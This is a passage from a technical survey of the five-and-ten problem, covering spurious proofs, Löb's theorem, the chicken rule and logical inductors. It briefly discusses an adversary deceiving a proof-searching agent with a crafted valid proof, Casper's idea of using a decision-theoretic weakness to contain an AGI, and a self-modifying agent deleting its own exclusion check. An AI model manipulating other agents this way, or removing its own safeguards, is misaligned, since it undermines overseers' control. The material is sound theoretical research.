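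Self-prediction has a drawback here too. In another of Wyeth's examples, an agent on an island wants to reach the next one. It swims very well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink and drown. AIXI jumps in because it plans to swim. An agent that predicts its later actions, and isn't sure that it will swim, may stay put. If arriving has utility 10, drowning −100 and staying put 0, it jumps only when it is more than about 91% sure of swimming. If it stays put, it never finds out that it would have swum. Wyeth thinks there is an inherent trade-off between trusting your own plans and being able to notice that something is interfering with them.

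The remaining loss is evidence about other agents. Two copies of the same AI, or two organisms that share genes, tend to act alike in similar situations, so one's choice is evidence about what the other will do. Meulemans and colleagues point out that an agent that updates only on percepts can't use this evidence.

Two robots running the same program stand on either side of a narrow door. Each can go or wait. A robot that goes alone gets 10, a robot that waits gets 0, and if both go, they jam the doorway and each gets −8. Each robot assigns 50% probability to both going and 50% to both waiting. Under the do(*a*) rule, a robot's decision to go leaves the other's chance of going at 50%. Going is then worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1, so both go and jam the doorway. A robot that conditions on its own action expects the other to go if it goes, so it waits. The Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two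 copies choose whether to cooperate, has the same structure.

A robot that ignores this evidence can still learn from repeated jams that the doorway gets blocked whenever it goes, but it can't infer this before the first jam. Causal decision theorists wouldn't consider that a flaw, since neither robot's choice affects the other's. But anyone who wants the robot to make that inference has to bring back the factor λ(*a* | *h*) / ρ(*a* | *h*), which also brings back the inference from taking the $10 to having damaged circuits.

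## How a proof-searching agent proves that the better action is worse

An agent that reasons by proof doesn't divide by probabilities, so it never computes 0/0 when it is certain of its own choice. It can still take the $5, even though every step of its reasoning is correct.

### The two programs

Demski and Garrabrant show the failure with two short programs. One is the universe U, the tiny program described earlier, which runs the agent A:

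```
U:
  if A() = 10, return 10
  if A() = 5, return 5
```

The agent looks for proofs about what each bill brings:

```
A:
  for a long, fixed time, search for proofs of statements of the form
    "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y"
    where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
  if the search finds one with x greater than y, return 5
  otherwise, return 10
```

The design looks cautious because the agent takes the $10 unless it can prove that taking the $5 would bring more. Fallenstein's agent with a fallback option works the same way if its fallback is to take the $10.

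Each program refers to the other, and A also refers to itself. This is possible because a program can contain instructions for rebuilding its own text, a technique called quining. A can therefore write out a statement about itself and search for a proof of it.

A proof here is a finite list of lines in a formal theory. Each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by fixed rules, so a program can check the list. The usual theory is Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Since numbers can encode programs and proofs, Peano arithmetic can express statements such as "A returns 5" and "this statement has a proof". Logicians write □X for "X has a proof".

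The "if" in the agent's statements is material implication, which is true whenever its first half is false. If A returns 5, then "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" and "if A() = 10 then U() = 10" are both true.

### The proof, line by line

Let P be the statement "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0".

1. Suppose P has a proof, and the agent searches long enough to find it.
2. P has x = 5 and y = 0, so the agent returns 5.
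3. The universe then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent didn't return 10, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. So if P has a proof, P is true.

All of this follows from the two programs, so the theory can itself prove line 5, which is □P → P in symbols. Löb's theorem states that a theory that proves □P → P also proves P. So P has a proof, and the agent finds it and takes the $5.

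Line 2 holds even if the search finds another proof first. A proof with x greater than y makes the agent return 5, and no proof makes it return 10.

Only P works this way. Three of the nine possible pairs have x greater than y, and the other two don't become true when the agent acts on them:

| Statement the agent proves | What happens | Is the statement true? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 brings 5, and 10 brings 0 | It takes the $5 and gets $5 | Yes |
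| 5 brings 10, and 10 brings 0 | It takes the $5 and gets $5 | No |
| 5 brings 10, and 10 brings 5 | It takes the $5 and gets $5 | No |

In the discussion of *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a commenter points out that proving "A returns 5" isn't the same as returning 5, since a program could respond to that proof by returning 10, as the chicken rule requires. This is correct, so line 2 is true only because of how the programmer wrote A.

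### Why Löb's theorem holds

Löb's theorem shows that a sound theory can prove □P → P only for the statements P it already proves, even though □P → P is true for every P, since whatever the theory proves is true.

The argument uses a self-referential sentence L, built much like a program that contains its own text. L is equivalent to "if L has a proof, then P". The argument also assumes that the theory proves □P → P.

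1. Suppose L has a proof. Then the theory proves "if L has a proof, then P".
2. Checking a proof is a finite calculation, so the theory also proves that L has a proof.
3. Combining these, the theory proves P. So if L has a proof, P has one too.
4. By □P → P, it follows that if L has a proof, P is true.
5. Line 4 is equivalent to L, so L now has a proof.
6. The theory can confirm that L has a proof, and line 4 then gives P.

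In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) writes this argument out in twelve lines and lists the conditions it needs. The theory must be able to form sentences like L and to combine a proof of an implication with a proof of its first half. Every theorem must be provably a theorem, and the theory must be able to prove that this holds in general, a condition known as Axiom 4.

Löb's theorem lets a theory conclude C only if the theory proves □C → C. It is not enough for □C → C to be true. *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* illustrates the difference with a puzzle that misreads the theorem as (□C → C) → C for every statement C. If C has no proof, □C is false, so □C → C is true, and the misreading implies that C is true. Since 2 = 1 has no proof, it would follow that 2 = 1. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent's source code makes it possible to prove □C → C.

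A better prover wouldn't help the agent, because P is true. The theory also proves "if A() = 10 then U() = 10" directly from the definition of U, and this doesn't contradict P. Together they imply only that A doesn't return 10, which is correct. The agent's error is treating a material implication as an estimate of what taking the $10 would bring. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) describes such a statement as true by accident, not because of any link between the universe and agents that take that action.

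### Deceiving an agent with a valid proof

Slepnev's worked example from March 2012 came out of a disagreement. The LessWrong user orthonormal suspected that an opponent could put something in its own code that would lead a proof-searching agent to a misleading proof. Vladimir Nesov doubted this, because a proof about what the agent does after reading that same proof would seemingly have to be longer than itself. Slepnev avoided this problem by using a short program, Q, to generate the proof.

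In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, the world pays $5 if the agent takes action 1 and $10 if it doesn't. A program Q gives the agent a proof to check. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, it solves the problem itself. Q searches all possible proofs and stops only when it finds one showing that action 1 pays $5 and any other action pays at most $5. If such a proof exists, Q finds it and the agent takes action 1, which makes the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the proof does exist, so the agent checks it, finds no error and takes the $5.

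Slepnev concluded that an agent's prover must do more than return only valid arguments, because valid arguments can lead the agent to choose arbitrary actions. In the comments, Nesov attributed the danger to Q's selectiveness. An ordinary search accepts any proof, but Q skips the natural ones and keeps looking for the misleading one. Q is also very slow because it goes through every proof in order. Slepnev had tried to find a version that builds the misleading proof directly, but failed.

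*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) describes a more general version. Suppose an agent always takes an action once it has a proof that it will take it, and the theory can prove this about the agent. Löb's theorem then gives a proof, for any action, that the agent takes it. Only the first such proof affects what the agent does, because the agent can then rule out the other actions. Casper suggests that a very capable system could have this weakness without anyone noticing, since it would matter only when the system came across such a proof. Casper also suggests that people might use the weakness to contain the system, but warns that it might not last.

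### The order of the search

Demski and Garrabrant concede that their agent is slightly rigged, because only a proof in favour of the $5 can change its choice. A more natural agent looks for any proofs about the outcomes of its actions and takes the better action, so its choice depends on which proofs it finds first. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because "taking the $5 yields $5" and "taking the $10 yields $10" follow almost directly from U.

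The Löbian argument is harder to apply to this agent because it requires showing that the agent would find a proof of "10 brings 0" before a proof of "10 brings 10". The agent must therefore know the order of its own search, and Benson-Tilsen marks two steps that need this knowledge. If those steps were always valid, the agent could prove by the same reasoning that it takes the $10, which would be a contradiction.

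Benson-Tilsen then works out what such an agent does when it knows its search order. For each action, the agent goes down a list of possible payoffs and asks a halting oracle (an imaginary device that always answers correctly) whether Peano arithmetic proves that the action brings that payoff. It records the first payoff for which the answer is yes, and then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. If actions tie, it takes the one with the higher number, which I take here to be the $10.

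For each action, the agent records either the true payoff or the first payoff on its list. If the theory proves a false payoff, it proves the true one as well, and the two conflict, so it proves that the agent doesn't take the action. Every payoff is then provable for that action, including the first on the list. Applied to the two bills, the theorem implies that the agent takes the $5 exactly when the first payoff it tries for the $10 is below $5 and also below the first payoff it tries for the $5:

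| First payoff tried for the $5 | First payoff tried for the $10 | Recorded for the $5 | Recorded for the $10 | Agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | the $5 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | the $5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | the $10 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | the $10 |

In the third row, the agent makes the right choice because of a spurious proof that taking the $5 yields nothing. If ties went to the $5, the agent would take the $5 under the same search order.

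Benson-Tilsen proves that trying the highest possible payoff first for every action is the only search order that guarantees the best action, whatever the payoffs turn out to be. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, describe an agent that searches this way, going through the outcomes from best to worst and taking the first action that it can prove leads to the current outcome. If the theory proved that the agent doesn't take some action, it would also prove that this action leads to the best outcome. The agent would then take either that action, which is a contradiction, or another that really leads to the best outcome, so a spurious proof can never make it choose an action with a worse outcome.

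This protection applies only when the agent reasons about itself. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always picks Low, where High, Med and Low bring outcomes 3, 2 and 1. The theory proves that the program doesn't pick Med, so it also proves that if the program picked Med, it would get 3. If the procedure checks Med before High, it reports Med as the program's best option. The method also needs an oracle. It can't identify the best action unless there is a proof that the action leads to a good outcome, which is a problem in a world with chance events.

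### When the spurious proof is the shorter one

Trying short proofs first is safe only while the non-spurious proofs are short. Slepnev changed the universe so that it runs a long, complicated calculation before paying the $10. This lengthens the non-spurious proof that the $10 is better, because that proof must include the calculation. The spurious proof stays about the same length, because it doesn't involve working out what happens when the agent takes the $10. A prover that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs could then find the spurious one first. Demski and Garrabrant draw the same conclusion about universes that are hard to predict, and a commenter in the discussion of *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* expects the risk to grow with the complexity of the universe.

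It is plausible that an agent searching strictly by length will fail, but none of this proves it, and an exchange under Slepnev's post didn't settle the question. There, orthonormal asked whether someone could design a universe in which such an agent always finds the spurious proof first, and Slepnev didn't know. A commenter, gRR, proposed several universes that search for proofs themselves. Slepnev objected that Löb's theorem requires a proof of "if the spurious statement is provable, it is true", and that this isn't obvious when the agent might find a different proof earlier. Ruling out earlier proofs by checking them one by one would make the spurious proof far longer than any of them.

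Proof length is also an unreliable sign of which consequences are genuine. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a universe where action 2 yields 5, and action 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 only if Peano arithmetic proves that doing so yields 10.

Almost all mathematicians think Peano arithmetic is consistent, so action 1 should be worth 10. But suppose the theory proved that. The agent would then take action 1, the theory could verify this, and it would have proved its own consistency, which Gödel showed that no consistent theory of this kind can do. So there is no such proof, and the agent takes action 2. The theory can also follow this reasoning, so it proves that the agent takes action 1 only if arithmetic is inconsistent, and therefore that action 1 brings 0. The misleading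 value has a short proof, and the sensible one has none of any length. The post argues that we should trust the intuition that action 1 would bring 10. (Troll Bridge, a later puzzle, has a similar structure.)

### Searches with a limit

Löb's theorem doesn't limit the length of the proof of P, but a real program has to stop searching at some point. In *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proved a version for limited searches. Let *p*(*k*) be a statement about a number *k*. Suppose the theory proves, for all *k* at once, that if *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* characters, then *p*(*k*) is true. Then the theory proves *p*(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold. The length limit can be a function other than *k* itself, as long as it grows sufficiently faster than the logarithm of *k*. How much faster depends on how much longer a proof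 becomes when the theory encodes it as a number, and Critch expects this increase in length to be modest in practical provers.

Critch applied the result to FairBot, a program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. FairBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it finds a proof of at most *k* characters that its opponent cooperates with it. Otherwise it defects. For large enough *k*, two FairBots cooperate with each other, because a proof that they cooperate would make them cooperate. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots do, and none gave the right answer with a valid argument. Most people expect both searches to run out without finding a proof, because each depends on the other.

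The five-and-ten agent has the same structure but a worse result. Suppose it searches for proofs of up to *k* characters, and let *p*(*k*) be P for that agent. If P has a proof within the limit, the agent finds it and takes the $5, so P is true. By Critch's theorem, P is provable for every large enough *k*. The proof fits within the limit because the general argument has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular *k* adds only a fixed amount plus the digits of *k*. Raising the limit from a million characters to a trillion lengthens the proof by about 20 binary digits.

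An agent whose limit is too low to reach any such proof takes the $10 by default. Raising the limit can therefore make the same agent switch to the $5.

### Being 95% sure of the situation

Demski and Garrabrant argue that this can happen even if the agent doubts whether it is in the five-and-ten problem. If it is 95% sure that it is, the usual problem can arise within that 95%.

Suppose that in the other 5% of cases both bills are worth their face value and the agent values them correctly. In the 95%, it has a spurious proof that the $10 brings nothing. The expected value of the $10 is then

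0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 10 = $0.50

while the $5 is worth $5 in both cases, so the agent takes the $5. This also makes the spurious statement true in the 95% case, so the Löbian argument still holds. The doubt would rescue the agent only if it gave the five-and-ten problem a probability below one half.

Dmytry, a commenter on Slepnev's post, suggested instead that the agent should assume a small chance of changing its mind, which would eliminate the wrong proofs. Slepnev replied that "A returns 5" would then no longer be a purely logical statement, so the agent would have to use conditional expectations instead of implications. He saw a more serious difficulty when the world contains a copy of the agent, such as a predictor that runs its program. If the agent and the copy share a source of randomness, whoever wrote the problem has in effect told the agent where its copy is. If they have separate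 sources, a random slip by the agent gives it no information about the copy, so it still faces the same logical question.

### Changing what the agent may infer

Other proposals try to block the bad proof by changing how the agent reasons about its action. Dmytry proposed hiding the agent's source code from it and treating its output as an unknown variable. Benson-Tilsen notes that if a universe responds only to the agent's output, the agent could consider every possible program in its place and prove what each would receive. Like putting a blank in place of the agent, this gives the right payoffs but doesn't let the agent recognise copies of itself by logical deduction, the ability Benson-Tilsen wanted to understand. Slepnev's related objection to Dmytry's proposal was that an agent seems to need its own source code to recognise which statements are about itself.

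Ahrenbach changes the logic by dropping Axiom 4, which says that an agent that believes something also believes that it believes it. Standard logics of knowledge and belief satisfy this axiom, but combined with self-referential sentences and the requirement that beliefs be consistent, it leads to contradictions through Löb's theorem. Ahrenbach's two logics instead require only that when an agent believes something, it can't rule out that it knows it. Such an agent could believe L without believing that it believes L, so step 2 of the argument for Löb's theorem fails.

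This remedy is hard to apply to a program that searches for proofs. For such a program, Axiom 4 is a fact about proof checking that Peano arithmetic can prove, so an agent that uses Peano arithmetic to reason about its own prover can't simply drop it. The change may also prevent FairBots from cooperating, since their cooperation depends on Löb's theorem. Ahrenbach leaves open whether agents using the new logics would cooperate.

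Ahrenbach's logics are also open to the knower paradox, a contradiction that doesn't involve Axiom 4. In these logics, whatever an agent knows is true, and the agent knows every theorem. Let S be the sentence "the agent doesn't know S". If the agent knew S, S would be true, so the agent wouldn't know it. Hence the agent doesn't know S. This proves S, so S is a theorem and the agent knows it, which is a contradiction. The logics avoid this only if they exclude sentences like S, but Ahrenbach argues that a logic for human-like agents must include them.

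Another option, which Casper describes, is to drop the rule that an action counterfactual must agree with what the agent can prove. The agent would then value the $10 at $10 even when it supposes that P has a proof. It would still take the $10 in that case, which would make P false, so line 5 of the argument fails and Löb's theorem no longer applies. Casper presents this as an answer to Troll Bridge, but it works here too, provided the agent already has a sound value for the $10.

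## The chicken rule

The usual protection against spurious proofs is the *chicken rule*, under which an agent that proves it will not take an action takes that action at once. The rule changes how the agent acts, not the logic it uses. It is named after the game in which two drivers head straight for each other to see who swerves.

### The rule as a program

Let S be the theory in which the agent searches for proofs, such as Peano arithmetic. The agent first runs an exclusion check and then a payoff search:

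```
A:
  exclusion check: for each action a,
    if S proves "A() ≠ a", return a
  payoff search: for each action a,
    find a number u such that S proves "if A() = a then U() = u"
  return the action with the highest u
```

*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev 2011) introduced this program and credited the idea jointly to Vladimir Nesov. In a comment, Nesov dated the rule to April of that year, when he had worded it as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity." Slepnev later posted a thought experiment with an oracle to a decision theory mailing list, and Nesov pointed out that the rule gave a much neater result in that setting. The oracle determines whether S proves a given statement, so neither search can run forever. In the program, Slepnev calls the exclusion check playing "chicken with the universe", and the name stuck.

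If S proves only true statements, the agent never carries out the seemingly perverse instruction to take an action because it has proved that it won't. The instruction matters because it makes such proofs impossible.

### Why the agent takes the $10

A theory is *sound* if everything it proves is true, and *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Every sound theory is consistent, but a consistent theory can prove false statements. We assume that S is sound.

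1. Suppose S proved, for some action, that the agent doesn't take it. The exclusion check would find such a proof and the agent would take an action that S proves it doesn't take. S would have proved something false, so there is no such proof.
2. S proves "if A() = 10 then U() = 10" from the text of U, without looking at the agent.
3. Suppose S also proved the spurious statement "if A() = 10 then U() = 0". U can't return both 10 and 0, so S would prove A() ≠ 10.
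4. Step 1 rules that out, so 10 is the only payoff that S proves for the $10. By the same argument, 5 is the only payoff it proves for the $5.
5. The payoff search records 10 and 5, and the agent takes the $10.

The order in which the payoff search goes through the proofs no longer matters, because there are no spurious ones to come across.

Without the rule, a proof of P ("5 brings 5, and 10 brings 0") made the agent take the $5, which made P true. With the rule, a proof of P, combined with step 2, gives a proof that the agent doesn't take the $10. If the exclusion check covers the $10 first, the agent then takes the $10 and receives $10, which makes P false. S can therefore no longer prove "if P has a proof, P is true", so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

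A commenter on Slepnev's post suggested a gentler rule, in which the agent ignores any action that it provably won't take and picks the best of the others. The reply was that S's proofs would then determine the agent's choice. If S proves that the agent takes the $5, the agent ignores the $10 and takes the $5, whatever the bills are worth. The agent that skips actions whose conditional expectation is 0/0 has the same defect.

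The drawback of this protection is that the agent can't know its own choice. It takes the $10, but S can't prove that it does, because S would then also prove that it doesn't take the $5. The five steps above do prove that it takes the $10, but they assume that S is sound, which S can't prove. A stronger theory can carry them out. If S is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms of set theory are enough. The agent reacts only to proofs in S, so it doesn't react to this one, and the stronger theory can be sound. One commenter assumed that the agent would react, and so concluded that any system able to carry out the proof must be unsound.

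### Where consistency is enough

Slepnev originally wrote that S would be inconsistent if A took an action that S had proved A wouldn't take. A reader, Misha, pointed out that S would only be unsound, and Slepnev corrected the post. If S proves "A doesn't take the $5" and A takes the $5, S has proved a false statement, but it is inconsistent only if it also proves that A takes the $5.

Whether S can prove this depends on the order of the exclusion check. Suppose the check covers the $10 first. If S proves that the agent doesn't take the $10, S can also prove that this proof exists, because checking a proof is a finite calculation. S therefore proves that the agent takes the $10, which contradicts the original proof. So if S is consistent, it can't prove that the agent doesn't take the $10.

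To reach the same contradiction for the $5, S would also have to prove that the check found nothing against the $10, meaning that a certain statement has no proof. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, so S would in effect be proving its own consistency, which Gödel showed it can't do. Commenters worked out that the $5 instead requires S to remain consistent when "S is consistent" is added as an axiom. With more actions, each one further down the list requires a stronger condition, but S meets them all if it is sound.

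The difference can cost the agent money. Let S be Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". Strange as it looks, this theory is consistent if Peano arithmetic is. Give it to an agent that checks the $10 first:

1. From the false axiom, S proves that S itself is inconsistent and so proves every statement.
2. S therefore proves that the exclusion check finds a proof against the $10 straight away, and that the agent takes the $10.
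3. It follows in S that the agent doesn't take the $5.
4. The actual check finds no proof against the $10, because S is consistent. It then finds the proof against the $5, and the agent takes the $5.

The payoffs don't affect this. An agent that had the same theory but checked the $5 first would take the $10, even if the $10 bill were fake.

### Copies and other agents

Slepnev's own example was Newcomb's problem. One box holds $1,000. A second holds $1 million if a predictor forecast that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. In the program, the predictor's forecast is another run of the agent's code. From the text of U, S proves that taking only the second box brings $1,000,000 and taking both brings $1,000. The same five steps then show that the agent takes only the second box.

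The agent doesn't need to know where its copies are. If U contained a scrambled version of the agent's code that S could prove equivalent to the original, the proofs of the payoffs would take it into account. This is an advantage over replacing the agent with a blank, which requires finding every copy first. The proof also works for a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical agents.

The method needs S to prove some payoff for every action. When S can't, Slepnev's program is to "break down and cry because the universe is unfair". Slepnev meant this failure to roughly match the informal idea of an unfair problem, such as one that rewards the agent for its source code instead of its action, but had no strong argument that the two coincide.

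The rule itself creates some of these failures. Suppose a different agent, which also plays chicken with S, decides how much money to leave under a cup. S can't prove which action that agent takes, for the same reason it can't prove its own agent's choice. An agent deciding whether to lift the cup will therefore usually be unable to prove what payoff lifting it would bring. For this reason, Slepnev was reluctant to claim a good solution for games between agents that aren't copies of each other.

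### Limited searches

No real program has an oracle, but Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, describes a version of the rule that a computer could run. The "diagonal method" is used to prove that no program can predict, for every program, whether it will halt. The proof relies on a program that consults its supposed predictor and does the opposite. Ismael's box with two lights works the same way. Nesov applies the method to the agent's own prover, where it only has to work until the agent has decided.

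Suppose that the proofs of "10 brings 10" and "5 brings 5" are each at most 1,000 characters long. A payoff search that goes through proofs in order of length will finish by the time it has covered all proofs of up to 1,000 characters, so only spurious proofs within that length can do harm. Stopping the exclusion check at 1,000 characters would still not be enough, because a shorter spurious proof could get past it.

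Suppose there is a 900-character proof that taking the $10 brings nothing. Combining it with the 1,000-character proof that taking the $10 brings $10, plus perhaps 50 characters to point out the contradiction, gives a proof of about 1,950 characters that the agent doesn't take the $10. An exclusion check that stops at 1,000 characters misses this longer proof. The payoff search then finds the 900-character spurious proof first, and the agent takes the $5.

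In the worst case, both payoff proofs have 1,000 characters, so the exclusion check should cover proofs of up to about 2,050 characters. In general, if the payoff proofs have length at most *L*, the check must cover proofs of up to slightly more than 2*L*. It will then find the exclusion proof that any harmful spurious proof would produce, and the agent would take the $10, refuting the exclusion proof. So there are no harmful spurious proofs.

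Doubling the length makes the search take far more computation, since it roughly squares the number of strings that could be proofs. The designer must also know *L* in advance. A commenter, endoself, objected that the length of the exclusion check is part of the agent's code, so a longer check may lengthen proofs about the agent and raise *L*. Nesov agreed that this could happen and replied that the designer needs an upper bound on *L* that holds however long the check is. This problem doesn't arise with the two bills, because the genuine proofs never mention the agent's code, but it might arise in a universe where the payout depends on a long calculation about the agent.

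Nesov assumes that S is sound, but if the proof searches are limited, assuming S is consistent is enough for every action. The check is then a finite calculation, so S can prove its results, including that the check found no proof against the actions covered earlier. If the agent took an action because the check found a proof against it, S would also prove that the agent took that action, which would make S inconsistent.

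For the same reason, S can prove what a limited agent does by writing out its entire run, but this proof is far too long for the agent to find before it acts. If the agent has an oracle, S has no such proof of any length.

Nesov also considers using the rule on events other than the agent's own choice. In one variant of Newcomb's problem, the agent is much more powerful than the predictor and can simulate it. Once the agent knows the forecast, it has no reason to leave the $1,000 behind, so the predictor should expect it to take both boxes and should therefore leave the second box empty. Nesov suggests that the agent should take both boxes if a short search proves that the predictor forecasts one box. If the predictor forecasts one box only when it can prove that the agent will take one, such a proof would make its own conclusion false. The agent then does not learn the forecast before it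 decides, though it may still be able to prove "if I take one box, the predictor forecast one". Wei Dai, another early contributor to this work, asked how the agent would know which parts of the world to treat this way. Nesov had no complete procedure and left the formal analysis as an open problem.

### Agents without an explicit rule

An agent that tries payoffs from best to worst avoids harmful spurious proofs without an exclusion check. The reason is easy to see in provability logic, which treats □ as an operation on whole statements and ignores what is inside them.

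*From halting oracles to modal logic* works through a universe that pays 10 for one action and 5 for the other. Let T be "the agent takes the $10" and W be "the universe pays 10". From the text of the universe, W is equivalent to T. An agent that tries the $10 first takes it if S proves that doing so brings 10, and otherwise ends up with the other bill, so T is equivalent to □(T → W). Replacing W by T gives:

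T ↔ □(T → T)

Every theory of this kind proves T → T, so the right-hand side is true and the agent takes the $10.

Now suppose the agent considers the $5 first. It takes the $5 if S proves "if I take the $5, I get $10". In this universe, the only way to get $10 is to take the $10 bill, so that statement is equivalent to "I don't take the $5". The agent therefore takes the $5 exactly if S proves that it won't. This is a chicken rule, though nobody explicitly wrote it into the program. A consistent S has no such proof, so the agent moves on to the $10 and takes it.

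Some spurious proofs still exist for these agents. When the agent tries the $10 first, S proves that it takes the $10, and so also proves "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $10". These proofs do no harm because the agent has already stopped searching by then.

Provability logic also lets a computer work out what such an agent does, even though the agent calls an oracle. This works only if the list of possible outcomes is finite and the agent learns about its universe only through proofs. The universe can still run the agent directly.

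| Version | Can a computer work out its choice? | What S must be | Can S prove the agent's choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion check with an oracle | Not in general | Sound | No |
| Exclusion check with limited searches | Yes, by running it | Consistent | Yes, but the proof is too long for the agent to find |
| Best payoff first, in provability logic | Yes, with finitely many outcomes | Sound in general, consistent for the two bills | Depends on the order in which it tries the actions |

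*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* considers agents that try the best payoff first, on problems in which the outcome provably depends only on the action. It proves that such an agent does at least as well as any rival decision procedure that can be written in provability logic, provided that the agent's theory is sound and can prove which action the rival takes and what payoff it gets. This holds because the agent either stops its search at the rival's action or has already found one that provably brings a payoff at least as good. According to a note under the post, the agent needs no special axioms for each problem, only a strong enough axiom about consistency, and the result should also hold for agents with an explicit exclusion check.

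In the universe that pays $10 only if Peano arithmetic is consistent, an agent limited to Peano arithmetic couldn't prove that the action brings $10. With "Peano arithmetic is consistent" as an extra axiom, the proof takes a line or two and the agent takes the $10.

### Is the rule necessary?

Oracle agents that know their own search order must try the highest payoff first to be sure of the best action. Benson-Tilsen's proof of this also covers unlimited payoffs, where no payoff is highest. The agent then starts each list with a symbol for infinity. If S proved that the agent doesn't take some action, it would also prove that the action brings an infinite payoff, and the agent would have to take an action with infinity recorded against it. No action brings an infinite payoff, so S would be unsound. Benson-Tilsen treats this as the counterpart of Nesov's exclusion check and states the conclusion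 in a heading, "Playing chicken is the only way to win".

Even a slightly pessimistic search order can make the agent take the worse box. Suppose a red box holds $100 and a blue box holds $20, and the agent first tries a payoff of $10 for the red box and $100 for the blue box. If S proves that the agent doesn't take the red box, S proves every payoff for it, so the agent records $10. For the blue box it records either $20 or $100, so it takes the blue box. This reasoning can be formalized in S, so S proves "if S proves that the agent doesn't take the red box, the agent doesn't take it". By Löb's theorem, S then proves that the agent doesn't take the red box, and the agent gets $20.

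The same reasoning explains why some form of the rule is hard to avoid. Consider an agent with an oracle that would take something else if S proved that it won't take the red box. S can prove this fact from the agent's code, so by Löb's theorem S proves that the agent doesn't take the red box, whatever the box contains. Once the agent has ruled out the box, it can prove any payoff for taking it, so it can't distinguish a universe in which the box holds $100 from one in which it holds $1 million. To be sure of taking the best box in all such universes, the agent must be prepared to take a box it has ruled out.

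This argument applies to agents that find every proof. An agent that checks short proofs first can still take the right bill without the chicken rule, as it does in the plain five-and-ten problem.

Benson-Tilsen is uncomfortable with the conclusion because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. An agent that could rewrite its code might also delete the exclusion check, which never finds anything and so looks like dead code, and it could then come across spurious proofs again. Benson-Tilsen reads the result as some evidence that agents which know every logical consequence of their beliefs may have no alternative, and as a reason to study agents that don't know every consequence.

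### The rule with probabilities

The obvious counterpart for an agent that works with probabilities is to immediately take any action to which it assigns probability zero. If the agent is certain only of true things, it can't assign probability zero to any action, because doing so would make it take that action. Every expectation conditional on an action is therefore defined. Alternatively, the designer can have the agent keep checking for proofs that it won't take an action, and give it beliefs that assign positive probability to everything S can't refute. S can't refute "I take the $10" or "I take the $5", so both get positive probability.

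The version of the rule that checks for probability zero requires the agent to know its own probabilities, but an agent's beliefs can describe themselves only with limited precision. Benson-Tilsen considers a framework from Paul Christiano and colleagues in which such beliefs can be accurate only up to a vanishingly small error. In that framework, the rule may guarantee only an infinitesimal probability, which is above zero but smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. An agent that rounds this to an ordinary number gets zero, and so divides by zero again.

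Even when the rule keeps every probability above zero, it protects an agent that uses probabilities less than one that uses proofs. A spurious proof that taking the $10 brings nothing conflicts with the genuine proof that it brings $10. Together they imply that the agent won't take the $10, and a proof of this triggers the rule. A bad conditional probability doesn't have to conflict with anything. The agent with a one-in-a-million chance of taking the $10, which valued the bill at −$98.90, was coherent. The rule would not fire, so the agent would go on taking the $5. Only a higher threshold, such as taking any action whose probability falls below one in a thousand, would make this agent take the $10 and find out what it is worth.

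## How learning agents keep wrong estimates, and how forced exploration corrects them

A rule that makes the agent take an unlikely action helps only if the agent can learn from the result. The usual model of a learner that reasons about its own choices is the *logical inductor*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to logical statements through a market of betting programs. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues designed it in *Logical Induction* (2016) for reasoners that must estimate whether a statement is true before they can prove or refute it. If an agent is a deterministic program, "this program returns 10" is such a statement, and the agent may not know whether it is true until it has finished running.

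### Probabilities as prices

Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on a given day is the inductor's probability for the statement, so a price of 75 cents means 75%. A separate process proves theorems one after another, and a share pays out once its statement is proved. The bettors, called *traders*, are programs that read the price history and place orders. Their running time on day *n* must be polynomial in *n*.

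Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has spent $5 on ten shares now worth $10, and it gains another 50 cents on every later day. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. A logical inductor is a market that no polynomial-time trader exploits. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such markets exist and gave an algorithm for one, though it is far too slow to use.

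Under this condition, if no trader can predict the late digits of π, the inductor learns to give "this digit is a 7" a probability of about 10%, because any other price would let a trader profit. But the condition removes only errors that traders can profit from, and no trader profits from an error about an action the agent never takes. An inductor may therefore never learn that a $10 bill is worth $10 if the agent never takes the bill.

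### A bet that the market always refunds

Garrabrant considered an agent that chooses between the two bills in every round. It takes the bill with the higher conditional expectation in the market and receives that bill's face value. Traders influence these expectations through conditional contracts. If the agent takes the $10, a contract on the $10 pays its buyer whatever the agent receives that round. Otherwise, the market refunds the purchase.

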